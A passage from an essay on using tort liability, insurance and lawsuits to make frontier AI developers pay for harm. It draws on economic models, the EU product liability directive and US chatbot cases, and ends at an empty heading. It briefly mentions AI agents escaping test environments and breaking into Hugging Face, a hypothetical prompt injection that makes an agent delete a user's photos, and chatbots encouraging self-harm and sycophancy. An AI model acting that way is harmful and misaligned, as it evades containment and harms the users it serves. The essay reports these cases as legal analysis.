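Several conditions made this possible. The treaty covered all the main producers, so a company that stopped making CFCs would not simply lose its sales to a less careful rival. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments first promised to halve CFC use, then tightened the schedule as the evidence and the substitutes improved, the kind of flexibility Collingridge recommended.

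Substitutes were essential, but companies had little reason to develop them without regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search in the early 1980s when regulation seemed less likely, then announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Even this success came too late to prevent lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projects that the Antarctic ozone layer will not recover until about 2066.

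Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has only a few leading producers, which should make a common rule easier to apply. But no substitute offers the same capabilities without the risks, and AI companies have far more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, according to Yeni Şafak.

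## Why liability might change the decision, and what other industries show

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments decided in advance which chemicals companies had to stop making. Under liability, a company decides what to sell and pays afterwards for the damage. If it has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage of 100 and will have to pay for all of it, it gains by spending up to 10 on a precaution that removes the risk. If it will have to pay only a twentieth, it would spend at most 0.5. Regulators don't have to work out which precaution is best, which helps when a company understands its models far better than outsiders do.

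### Negligence and strict liability

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed how negligence and strict liability affect a company's behaviour. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. In an invented example, a company is deciding how much to test a model, and an accident would cause harm of 100.

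| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of an accident | Testing plus expected harm | Company pays under strict liability | Company pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard | 3 | 4% | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Extensive | 6 | 2% | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Standard testing has the lowest total cost, and the company chooses it under either rule. Under strict liability, it does so because its own costs equal the total. Under negligence, if courts treat standard testing as reasonable care, the company does that much testing and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

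The two rules lead to different results when the company decides whether to release the model at all. Suppose the release is worth 5. Under negligence, it costs the company only 3, so the company goes ahead even though testing and expected harm come to 7. Under strict liability, the company would pay the full 7, so it doesn't release the model. Economists call this choice the activity level. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared how the two rules affect both activity level and care.

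Much of the danger from AI may come from decisions that courts rarely examine. A court can ask whether a developer skipped a test that careful developers run, so negligence can cover a developer that puts off known safety work. But a court is unlikely to decide that a careful company would not have trained such a capable model, or would have released it a year later. If a model still carries a serious risk after the company has run every known test, only strict liability makes the company pay when that risk causes harm.

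Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care was reasonable and how much the company took. Negligence therefore gives the company little legal reason to take precautions that are hard for a court to observe, such as giving serious attention to a tester's warning.

Negligence has advantages too. When a developer, an app maker and a user could each have prevented an accident, strict liability may split the loss so that none of them bears all of it. Under negligence, a company that was the only careless party pays for the whole loss. An essay in Lawfare argues for negligence on the separate ground that product liability draws attention to a system's features and away from the people who designed and tested it.

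### How large the liability share has to be

In the earlier race example, doing the safety work first costs 10 + *b*, while deferring it has an expected cost of 10 + 100λ. The company therefore does the work first only when λ is above *b*/100. This threshold is 0.4 when *b* is 40 and 0.8 when *b* is 80. When *b* is above 100, the company defers the work even if it must pay full compensation.

Liability can also reduce *b* if it applies to every competitor. Suppose waiting costs a company 40 if its rival rushes, but only 20 if its rival waits too. With λ at 0.3, each company does the safety work if it expects the other to, and defers it otherwise. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate levels of danger. With λ above 0.4, each company does the work whatever its rival does.

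One reason λ is low is that the cause of a harm can be hard to prove. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50 percent. Suppose 100 people each lose money to a fraudulent message, and one developer's model wrote 30 of the messages, but nobody can tell which. Each victim can show only a 30 percent probability, so the developer pays none of them. Some courts have instead divided damages according to probability. The developer would then pay each victim 30 percent of the loss, which adds up to the harm its model did.

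Harm spread thinly over many people may never reach a court. If a million people each lose $50, the total is $50 million, but no individual will spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer to recover $50. A group lawsuit can solve this when the cases are similar enough. Even successful claims are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

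Delay lowers the share further. For a company that could earn 10 percent a year on its money, a payment due in five years costs 62 percent as much as one due today. If victims claim for 40 percent of the harm, win half of those claims and wait five years for the money, λ is about 0.12. The company in the example then defers whenever *b* is above about 12.

A company's limited assets also keep λ low. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and investments would cover about 13 percent of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Creditors could also take the rest of the business, but it might not be worth much after the company had caused a catastrophe.

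Courts could correct for some missed cases by raising the damages in the others. If a company pays in only one case out of four, making it pay four times the harm in that case makes its expected payment equal the harm. Shavell considers this one of the few good economic reasons for punitive damages, which are awards above the victim's loss. Higher damages can't work for a disaster so large that the company cannot pay or no court remains to order payment.

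### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, has designed a liability system for such disasters. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises its three parts as strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

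The strict liability would come from an old legal rule for activities the law calls abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the owner pays for injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution. To fall under the rule, an activity must be uncommon and must be risky to others even when done carefully. The first requirement could be a problem, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but a court could still find that training frontier models is uncommon because few companies do it. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

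The most original proposal in Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to use punitive damages to "pull forward" the expected liability for a catastrophe into smaller cases where a company can still pay.

Suppose a release has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does $20 million in damage, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 million from the accident and $10 million from the catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the company would pay nothing for the catastrophe. Under ordinary strict liability, its expected liability is only $2 million. To make the company bear the other $10 million, a court would add $100 million to the award whenever the smaller accident happened, since that accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

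Suppose a safeguard costing $3 million would halve both risks. With ordinary damages, it saves the company only $1 million, so the company doesn't buy it. The punitive damages raise that saving to $6 million, so the company buys it.

The weak point of the calculation is the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability were one in 10,000 instead, the punitive award would have to be $1 billion, or 50 times the compensation. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so a court could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. American law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional.

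A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. In the example, a $1 million patch that stopped only the small accident would save the company all $12 million in expected liability, but the expected $10 million of catastrophic harm would remain. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of reducing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable one.

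The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might qualify. It did little economic damage, but better containment of the agents would have prevented it and would also reduce the chance of a much worse escape. A chatbot's wrong answer about a refund would not qualify, because correcting it would not make a catastrophe less likely.

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of companies that have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell supports it where insurers can observe a company's precautions and charge careless companies more. Where they can't, full insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care, because the company pays the same premium whether it is careful or not.

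### Product liability and safe harbours

In 2024, the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, proposed a more familiar approach in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. It would place liability mainly on the developers of the riskiest systems. The general economic case is that developers can often prevent a fault more cheaply than customers can, because correcting a model once corrects it for every business that uses it. The Center calls the framework "light-touch" because it builds on existing product liability law. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* offered state lawmakers a model bill that takes a similar approach.

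The need to prove a defect limits both proposals. A victim whose computer network is damaged by a stranger's AI agent may lose a product liability case if nobody knows how to build a safer agent, but would win under Weil's rule. Product liability therefore fits known faults such as OpenAI's sycophantic update, while Weil's rule also covers dangers that no developer yet knows how to remove.

Safe harbours protect companies from some lawsuits if they follow an agreed standard. They give a company a clear target and could reward it for finishing safety work before release. A clear target matters because, according to Shavell, companies unsure what a court will consider reasonable may take excessive care. But if the standard is too low, a company has little legal reason to exceed it. In the race example, if the standard leaves out the safety work the company is considering, a company with complete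 protection has a λ of zero and defers that work whenever *b* is above zero.

A limited safe harbour would reduce this problem. It could protect companies from punitive damages but still require them to compensate victims, or it could expire unless experts updated the standard. It could also exclude dangers that a company knew about but the standard had missed. Each limit would make the protection less valuable, so fewer companies would try to qualify.

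### Objections

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that lawsuits can encourage responsible practices but should play a smaller part than regulation. Courts usually act after an injury, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Expecting to pay damages can also influence a company before anyone is hurt. This reply depends on companies taking the expected cost seriously. The volunteers in the race experiment barely responded to higher potential losses, though their stakes were tiny.

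Liability could also favour rich companies, which can afford lawyers and large insurance premiums. But without compulsory insurance, small companies have an advantage too, because they can go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid. Insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities would spare most startups, but not one that built a frontier model with borrowed money.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because they can't monitor or withdraw copies of a model and often earn nothing from the people who use them. Strict liability discourages activity by the right amount only when a company receives the benefits as well as paying for the harm. A developer that pays for the harm from an open model but receives little of its value will release too few models. Courts could reduce the problem by charging the developer only for harm that would not have happened with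 models already available. The argument for liability remains strong when an open model adds a serious new danger.

A country that imposes liability may also worry about giving foreign rivals an advantage. Its courts can apply the same rules to foreign companies that sell there, as they do with imported cars. But the courts have little power over a company that has no assets or customers in the country, including one that publishes a model's weights abroad. The domestic companies' *b* then stays high because such a competitor can still rush.

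### Research and medical devices

The fear that liability discourages innovation is easier to test in other industries because they have faced large changes in legal risk. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs and research spending at manufacturing firms. At their average level, liability costs increased research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. Low and moderate costs increased this spending, but very high costs reduced it.

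This makes sense if firms respond to lawsuits by developing safer products. But the study compared large American firms in the 1980s with one another, so some of the relationship may exist because firms with many new products both spend more on research and pay more for liability insurance.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found the opposite when liability risk rose suddenly. In the late 1980s, jaw implants and silicone breast implants began causing serious problems. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers then began withdrawing from the implant market, even for unrelated devices such as heart valves.

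Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests the cause was the loss of materials rather than a general fear of implants.

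The lost devices cost an estimated $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting the benefit of fewer faulty products. Congress protected material suppliers from most of these lawsuits in 1998, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. It didn't rise above its normal level to make up for the lost years, so companies had apparently given up some inventions instead of postponing them.

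Like DuPont, a frontier AI developer supplies one general product to many industries. If the developer were liable for every mistake a hospital's software made, it might stop selling to hospitals. It might do so even if the software did more good than harm, because medicine would be a small part of its revenue and a large part of its legal risk. But DuPont did not design the implants, while an AI developer does design its model. The DuPont case is therefore a better argument against making developers pay for other companies' design mistakes than against making them pay for their own.

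Other results from medicine are less alarming. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo found less patenting of medical devices in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, probably because doctors there had less reason to buy safer equipment. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) looked at leading device firms and found that lawsuits reduced new products in the affected categories, even at firms that had not been sued. It found no spread to other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

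### Small aircraft

Small aircraft provide the clearest evidence that liability can reduce safety. Lawsuits against their manufacturers increased sharply from the 1970s, and annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 percent. Pilots kept flying older aircraft, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet increased the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built aircraft, which were more dangerous.

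A similar problem could arise in AI if liability delayed a safer model and people kept using an older one. The danger is probably smaller for hosted models, because the company can improve or withdraw the old one, and liability for it would give the company a reason to do so. Aircraft makers could not have afforded to recall thousands of privately owned planes built decades earlier.

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this change to study how pilots and owners behave when they can no longer sue. A manufacturer can do little to change an aircraft when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people flying it. Helland and Tabarrok analysed a sample of 20,000 from records covering more than 210,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003.

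Aircraft accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Tabarrok reports a published estimate of a 13.6 percent reduction, approximately, in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners flew these aircraft less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else will bear the cost.

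The finding is a good argument against compensating users for risks they can easily control. A programmer who can sue over every error in AI-written code may check the code less carefully. But the finding has little relevance to victims of fraud or cyberattacks, who didn't choose to use the model and could have done little to make it safer. The study also holds the manufacturers' behaviour fixed by design, so it can't show whether liability led them to design safer aircraft.

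### The nuclear industry's cap

American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance and a limit on liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $165 million for each reactor they own. With about 95 reactors, around $16 billion is available. Above that amount, the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do.

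The cap keeps λ low for the worst accidents. If an accident did $160 billion in damage, the whole industry would pay a tenth of it. But a higher legal limit might not have achieved much more. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit for the 2011 accident, and in 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The company couldn't pay on its own, so the government had to rescue it.

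The shared fund has an advantage that Shavell's simple model leaves out, which is that it gives companies a reason to care how safely their competitors operate. A company that owns ten reactors could owe $1.65 billion for a competitor's accident. A similar fund for AI could give developers a reason to report a reckless rival. It could also help the rival, because the others would pay for part of the damage it caused. The fund would work better if companies with weaker safeguards had to contribute more.

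### Insurers and AI

Weil's insurance requirement works only if insurers will sell the coverage. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reports that another insurer considered the technology too much of a "black box". AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

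Insurers are especially worried that one fault could cause many claims at once. AI Central quotes Kevin Kalinich, a specialist at the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. A fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of such claims, but insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at the same time.

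Exclusions became easier to adopt in January 2026, when the organisation that writes standard American policy forms published optional ones for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Berkley went further with an exclusion for the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, which National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* calls "absolute". Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that many older policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI, but that can change at renewal.

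Frontier developers need far more insurance than they can buy. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law requiring that much cover today would stop companies from releasing frontier models unless it also created a shared fund like the nuclear industry's.

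Even small insurance policies can encourage some care. According to the same article, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which gives the developer something close to an outside audit. Riedenstein notes that after insurers became nervous about cyberattacks, they helped make it standard to require a second proof of identity at login, known as multi-factor authentication. But an insurer with only $50 million at stake has little reason to study a danger that could cost a thousand times as much.

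The attack on Hugging Face shows how someone other than the developer can end up paying for the harm. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says that a victim's cyber insurance may well cover an attack by an AI agent. The developer's own policy may not cover its liability, partly because policies for professional mistakes generally require a wrongful act by the company. If the victim's insurer pays and can't recover the money from the developer, the victim is compensated but the developer's λ is still zero.

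Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses. Such a guarantee could make insurance available where there is none now, but it would move part of the cost of a catastrophe from developers to taxpayers. The government could preserve some of developers' incentive to be careful by charging for the guarantee, and charging more for models with weaker safeguards.

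## AI liability in courts and legislatures

How much of the harm a developer pays for depends on which country's law applies and what kind of harm its system causes. The European Union has extended strict liability to software. In the United States, families and state governments are testing older laws in court while Congress debates new ones.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law, and both impose strict liability. Member states had to bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market from that day.

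Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The preamble, which the Council of the European Union published with the agreed text, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider foreseeable misuse and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under the preamble, a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if it lists everything that might go wrong. Snapchat's advance apology for My AI would therefore have been little use as a defence.

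The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is hard with a neural network because even its developer may be unable to explain its failures, so the new rules make proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company hand over relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

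If a case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Faults that appear after release

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it had sold the product. This defence is much less reasonable for software that the company keeps changing than for a ladder that rusts in a customer's garden. Article 11(2) of the new directive removes it when the defect results from software, a related digital service, a substantial modification, or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

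A manufacturer counts as having control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. When the German government introduced its own version of the law, it justified this on the grounds that a manufacturer able to change a product can also prevent its faults, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

A company that knowingly released a faulty model could not have used the old defence that the fault arose after release. Article 11(2) matters more for what the company does afterwards. If it meant to fix a fault later and never did, it is liable for injuries that the missing update would have prevented. It is also liable for faults that an update introduces. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 would be an example if it had made someone ill. Nobody has to establish when a fault first arose inside a trained model,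 which might be impossible.

The directive doesn't oblige companies to supply updates, so under it a company may leave a fault unfixed and pay for the injuries. The duty to provide security updates comes from a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Its preamble explains this division in *Recital 31*, available from Prighter.

Manufacturers also keep the development risk defence, under which a company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so putting off a known test does not help a company use the defence. But people injured by a danger nobody could have detected get no compensation, whereas they would under Gabriel Weil's proposal.

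The outcome is less clear if researchers learn to detect a fault after release, while the company can still repair it. The preamble applies the test to the whole period of the manufacturer's control, which suggests that the company would then lose the defence. But Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, and a company would no doubt argue for the earlier date.

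### A claim, step by step

Suppose a company releases an AI agent in January 2027 that organises files on home computers. It has put off testing whether text hidden in a web page could trick the agent into deleting files. In March, researchers publish an attack that does this. The company prepares a fix but holds it back until July because the fix slows the agent. In May, a customer in Germany asks the agent to summarise a web page in which a criminal has hidden instructions, and the agent deletes ten years of her family photographs. She pays a specialist €2,000 to recover them.

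The agent is a product, and the law covers the loss of private data. Her computer's log shows that the agent deleted the files while reading the page, which makes her claim plausible. The court therefore orders the company to produce its test plans and its emails about the fix. These documents show that the company knew of the attack and had a fix ready, which is strong evidence of a defect. Such a defect would be expected to result in deleted files, so the court can presume that the defect caused her loss.

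| What the company argues | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The attack was unknown in January, so the defect arose later | Fails under Article 11(2), because the company could have updated the agent |
| A criminal caused the damage | Fails, because a third party's role does not reduce the company's liability |
| Nobody could have discovered the fault | Fails, because a test for it existed before release |
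| The customer agreed to terms that exclude liability | Fails, because a contract can't limit this liability |
| The customer didn't install the fix | Fails here, but could succeed if the company had offered the fix before May |

The company owes her €2,000. If the photographs had belonged to her wedding photography business, it would owe nothing under the directive, which excludes data used for professional purposes. It would also owe nothing if the criminal had used the agent to empty her bank account, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

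Even this fairly favourable law may not change the company's decision. Suppose the company expects 10,000 customers to lose €2,000 each, €20 million in total. Delaying release to finish the test and the fix would cost it €3 million in lost revenue, and it will pay for the fix either way. It then gains by releasing first if it expects fewer than 15 percent of the victims to claim and win. Few people would hire a lawyer over €2,000. Jones Day nevertheless expects more litigation, partly because approved organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers and outside investors increasingly finance such cases.

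### Harms the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI after the break-in of July 2026. Privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own, although other laws may cover them. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent message written by a chatbot has no claim under the directive, so it does not change λ for that kind of harm.

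Bad advice is a harder case, because information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court decided that, under the old directive, the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that its answers are information too. The injured person would reply that the chatbot is software and that its design produced the answer. That seems the better argument when a safeguard was missing.

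The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into its own product, the business is liable for the software's faults, not the original developer. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers may still be acting commercially, since the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. But Article 11(2) is less useful against a developer of open weights, because the developer can't make anyone install a safer version.

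If a commercial developer supplies a faulty model that another company builds into a product, the victim can usually claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then dispute how to divide it. This helps the victim when one company is insolvent or hard to find. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer may also have to pay.

Products that were on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old law unless someone substantially modifies them. AI companies replace their models so quickly that the new rules should cover most commercial use within a year or two.

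### National versions and the withdrawn proposal

Hungary adopted its law implementing the EU product liability directive in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition*. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. That could matter when a hospital's software runs on another company's model.

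Other countries were late in writing the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law. France and Spain had reported no significant progress when Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) appeared in early November. Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the older national law.

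The rules are meant to be the same everywhere, but countries may exclude the development risk defence. According to Jones Day, Finland's draft did so, while the Swedish and German drafts kept the defence, partly to keep insurance prices predictable. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable fault. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden also proposed to help claimants whose difficulties of proof are less than "excessive".

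In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a developer's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. Companies as well as individuals could have claimed under it for any harm that national law recognises, including some that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, so claims based on carelessness now depend on ordinary national law. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) links the withdrawal to wider doubts in Europe about over-regulation and to the American move towards deregulation.

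The United Kingdom still applies a 1987 Act based on the old European rules. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing parts of it. The Commission proposes to cover software, AI systems and the design features of online platforms, and to let courts presume a defect when a claimant would find it exceptionally difficult to prove their case. Manufacturers would keep their existing defences, with changes for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report late that year, according to its *Product liability* page. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so British users are unlikely to benefit before 2028. Northern Ireland is an exception because it has to adopt the EU directive under its post-Brexit trading arrangements.

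### The American chatbot cases

Product liability in the United States comes mostly from state law, and judges have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive business practices.

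Garcia also sued Google and the app's two founders, who had worked on the chatbot that Google held back in 2020. She alleged that the founders left Google to release technology it had considered too dangerous. If so, Google's caution moved the risk to a smaller company with fewer assets to pay for any harm.

Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage of the case. She let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. European law draws a similar line between software and information.

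Conway's ruling allowed the case to continue, but it didn't establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death, and it doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the companies and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide those questions. The lawsuits may have contributed to Character.AI's decision in November 2025 to stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, although regulators were also putting pressure on the company by then.

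Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. They claim that GPT-4o was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger.

They allege in their complaint that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 2024 to beat a Google announcement by one day, and that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The week of testing matches what OpenAI employees told The Washington Post in 2024, but those employees did not say that Google was the reason for the date. Leaks have not settled whether it was, but internal emails could if the case reaches trial.

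OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam Raine violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was ongoing in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*.

Proving that OpenAI rushed would not be enough for the parents to win. Under strict liability, the court looks at whether the product was defective, and the reason for the launch date hardly matters. Under negligence, the reason matters more, but the parents would also have to show that longer testing would probably have revealed the fault and led to a fix. The rushed tests that employees described were for catastrophic risks, so even six months of them might not have revealed a problem with long conversations about suicide. OpenAI admitted on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards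 can become less reliable in long exchanges, which gives the parents a more specific fault to cite.

The harm alleged in a December 2025 suit is closer to an externality. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. She had not agreed to OpenAI's terms or chosen to take any risk with its product. The son's actions will make causation hard to prove, but OpenAI can't easily argue that she misused the product.

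Courts have been less receptive when the only harm is to a person's reputation. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The judge found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and gave weight to the company's warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and Walters could not show any loss.

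Writers have recovered far more money than victims of chatbots' advice. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 titles. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the writers didn't have to prove what each copy had cost them. Those victims of chatbots' advice have no such minimum, and each has to prove a loss and its cause.

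### Suits by states and nonprofits

States can sue AI developers without waiting for an injured person to do so. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot had given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. These details come from Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

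Penalties of this kind usually go to the state, and the victims may receive nothing. The penalties can still influence a company, because it loses the same amount whoever receives the money. A state can also sue over many small harms at once, which individual victims rarely do.

The broadest case began on 12 November 2026 in San Francisco. Four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*.

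The suit makes a single claim, under California's law against unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. They cite incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they also cite a statement in an Anthropic filing that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover such a disaster. The companies' warnings are evidence of what their leaders believe, not court findings about how likely a catastrophe is.

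Private plaintiffs can't get damages under this law, but if the nonprofits won, they could get an order to stop. Such an order is more useful than damages against a disaster that no company could afford to pay for. It would also change *b* in the decision rule, because with all five companies under the same order, none would lose customers to the other four by waiting. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the nonprofits want the halt to last long enough for safety measures to catch up. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could carry on.

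The nonprofits face several obstacles. They can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Nuisance claims have also succeeded in California, where paint manufacturers had to pay to remove lead paint from homes, but that paint was already on the walls, and the greatest dangers in this case lie in the future. A judge would also have to define "more capable" and supervise research at five companies, which many judges would rather leave to legislators.

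### Bills in Congress and Illinois

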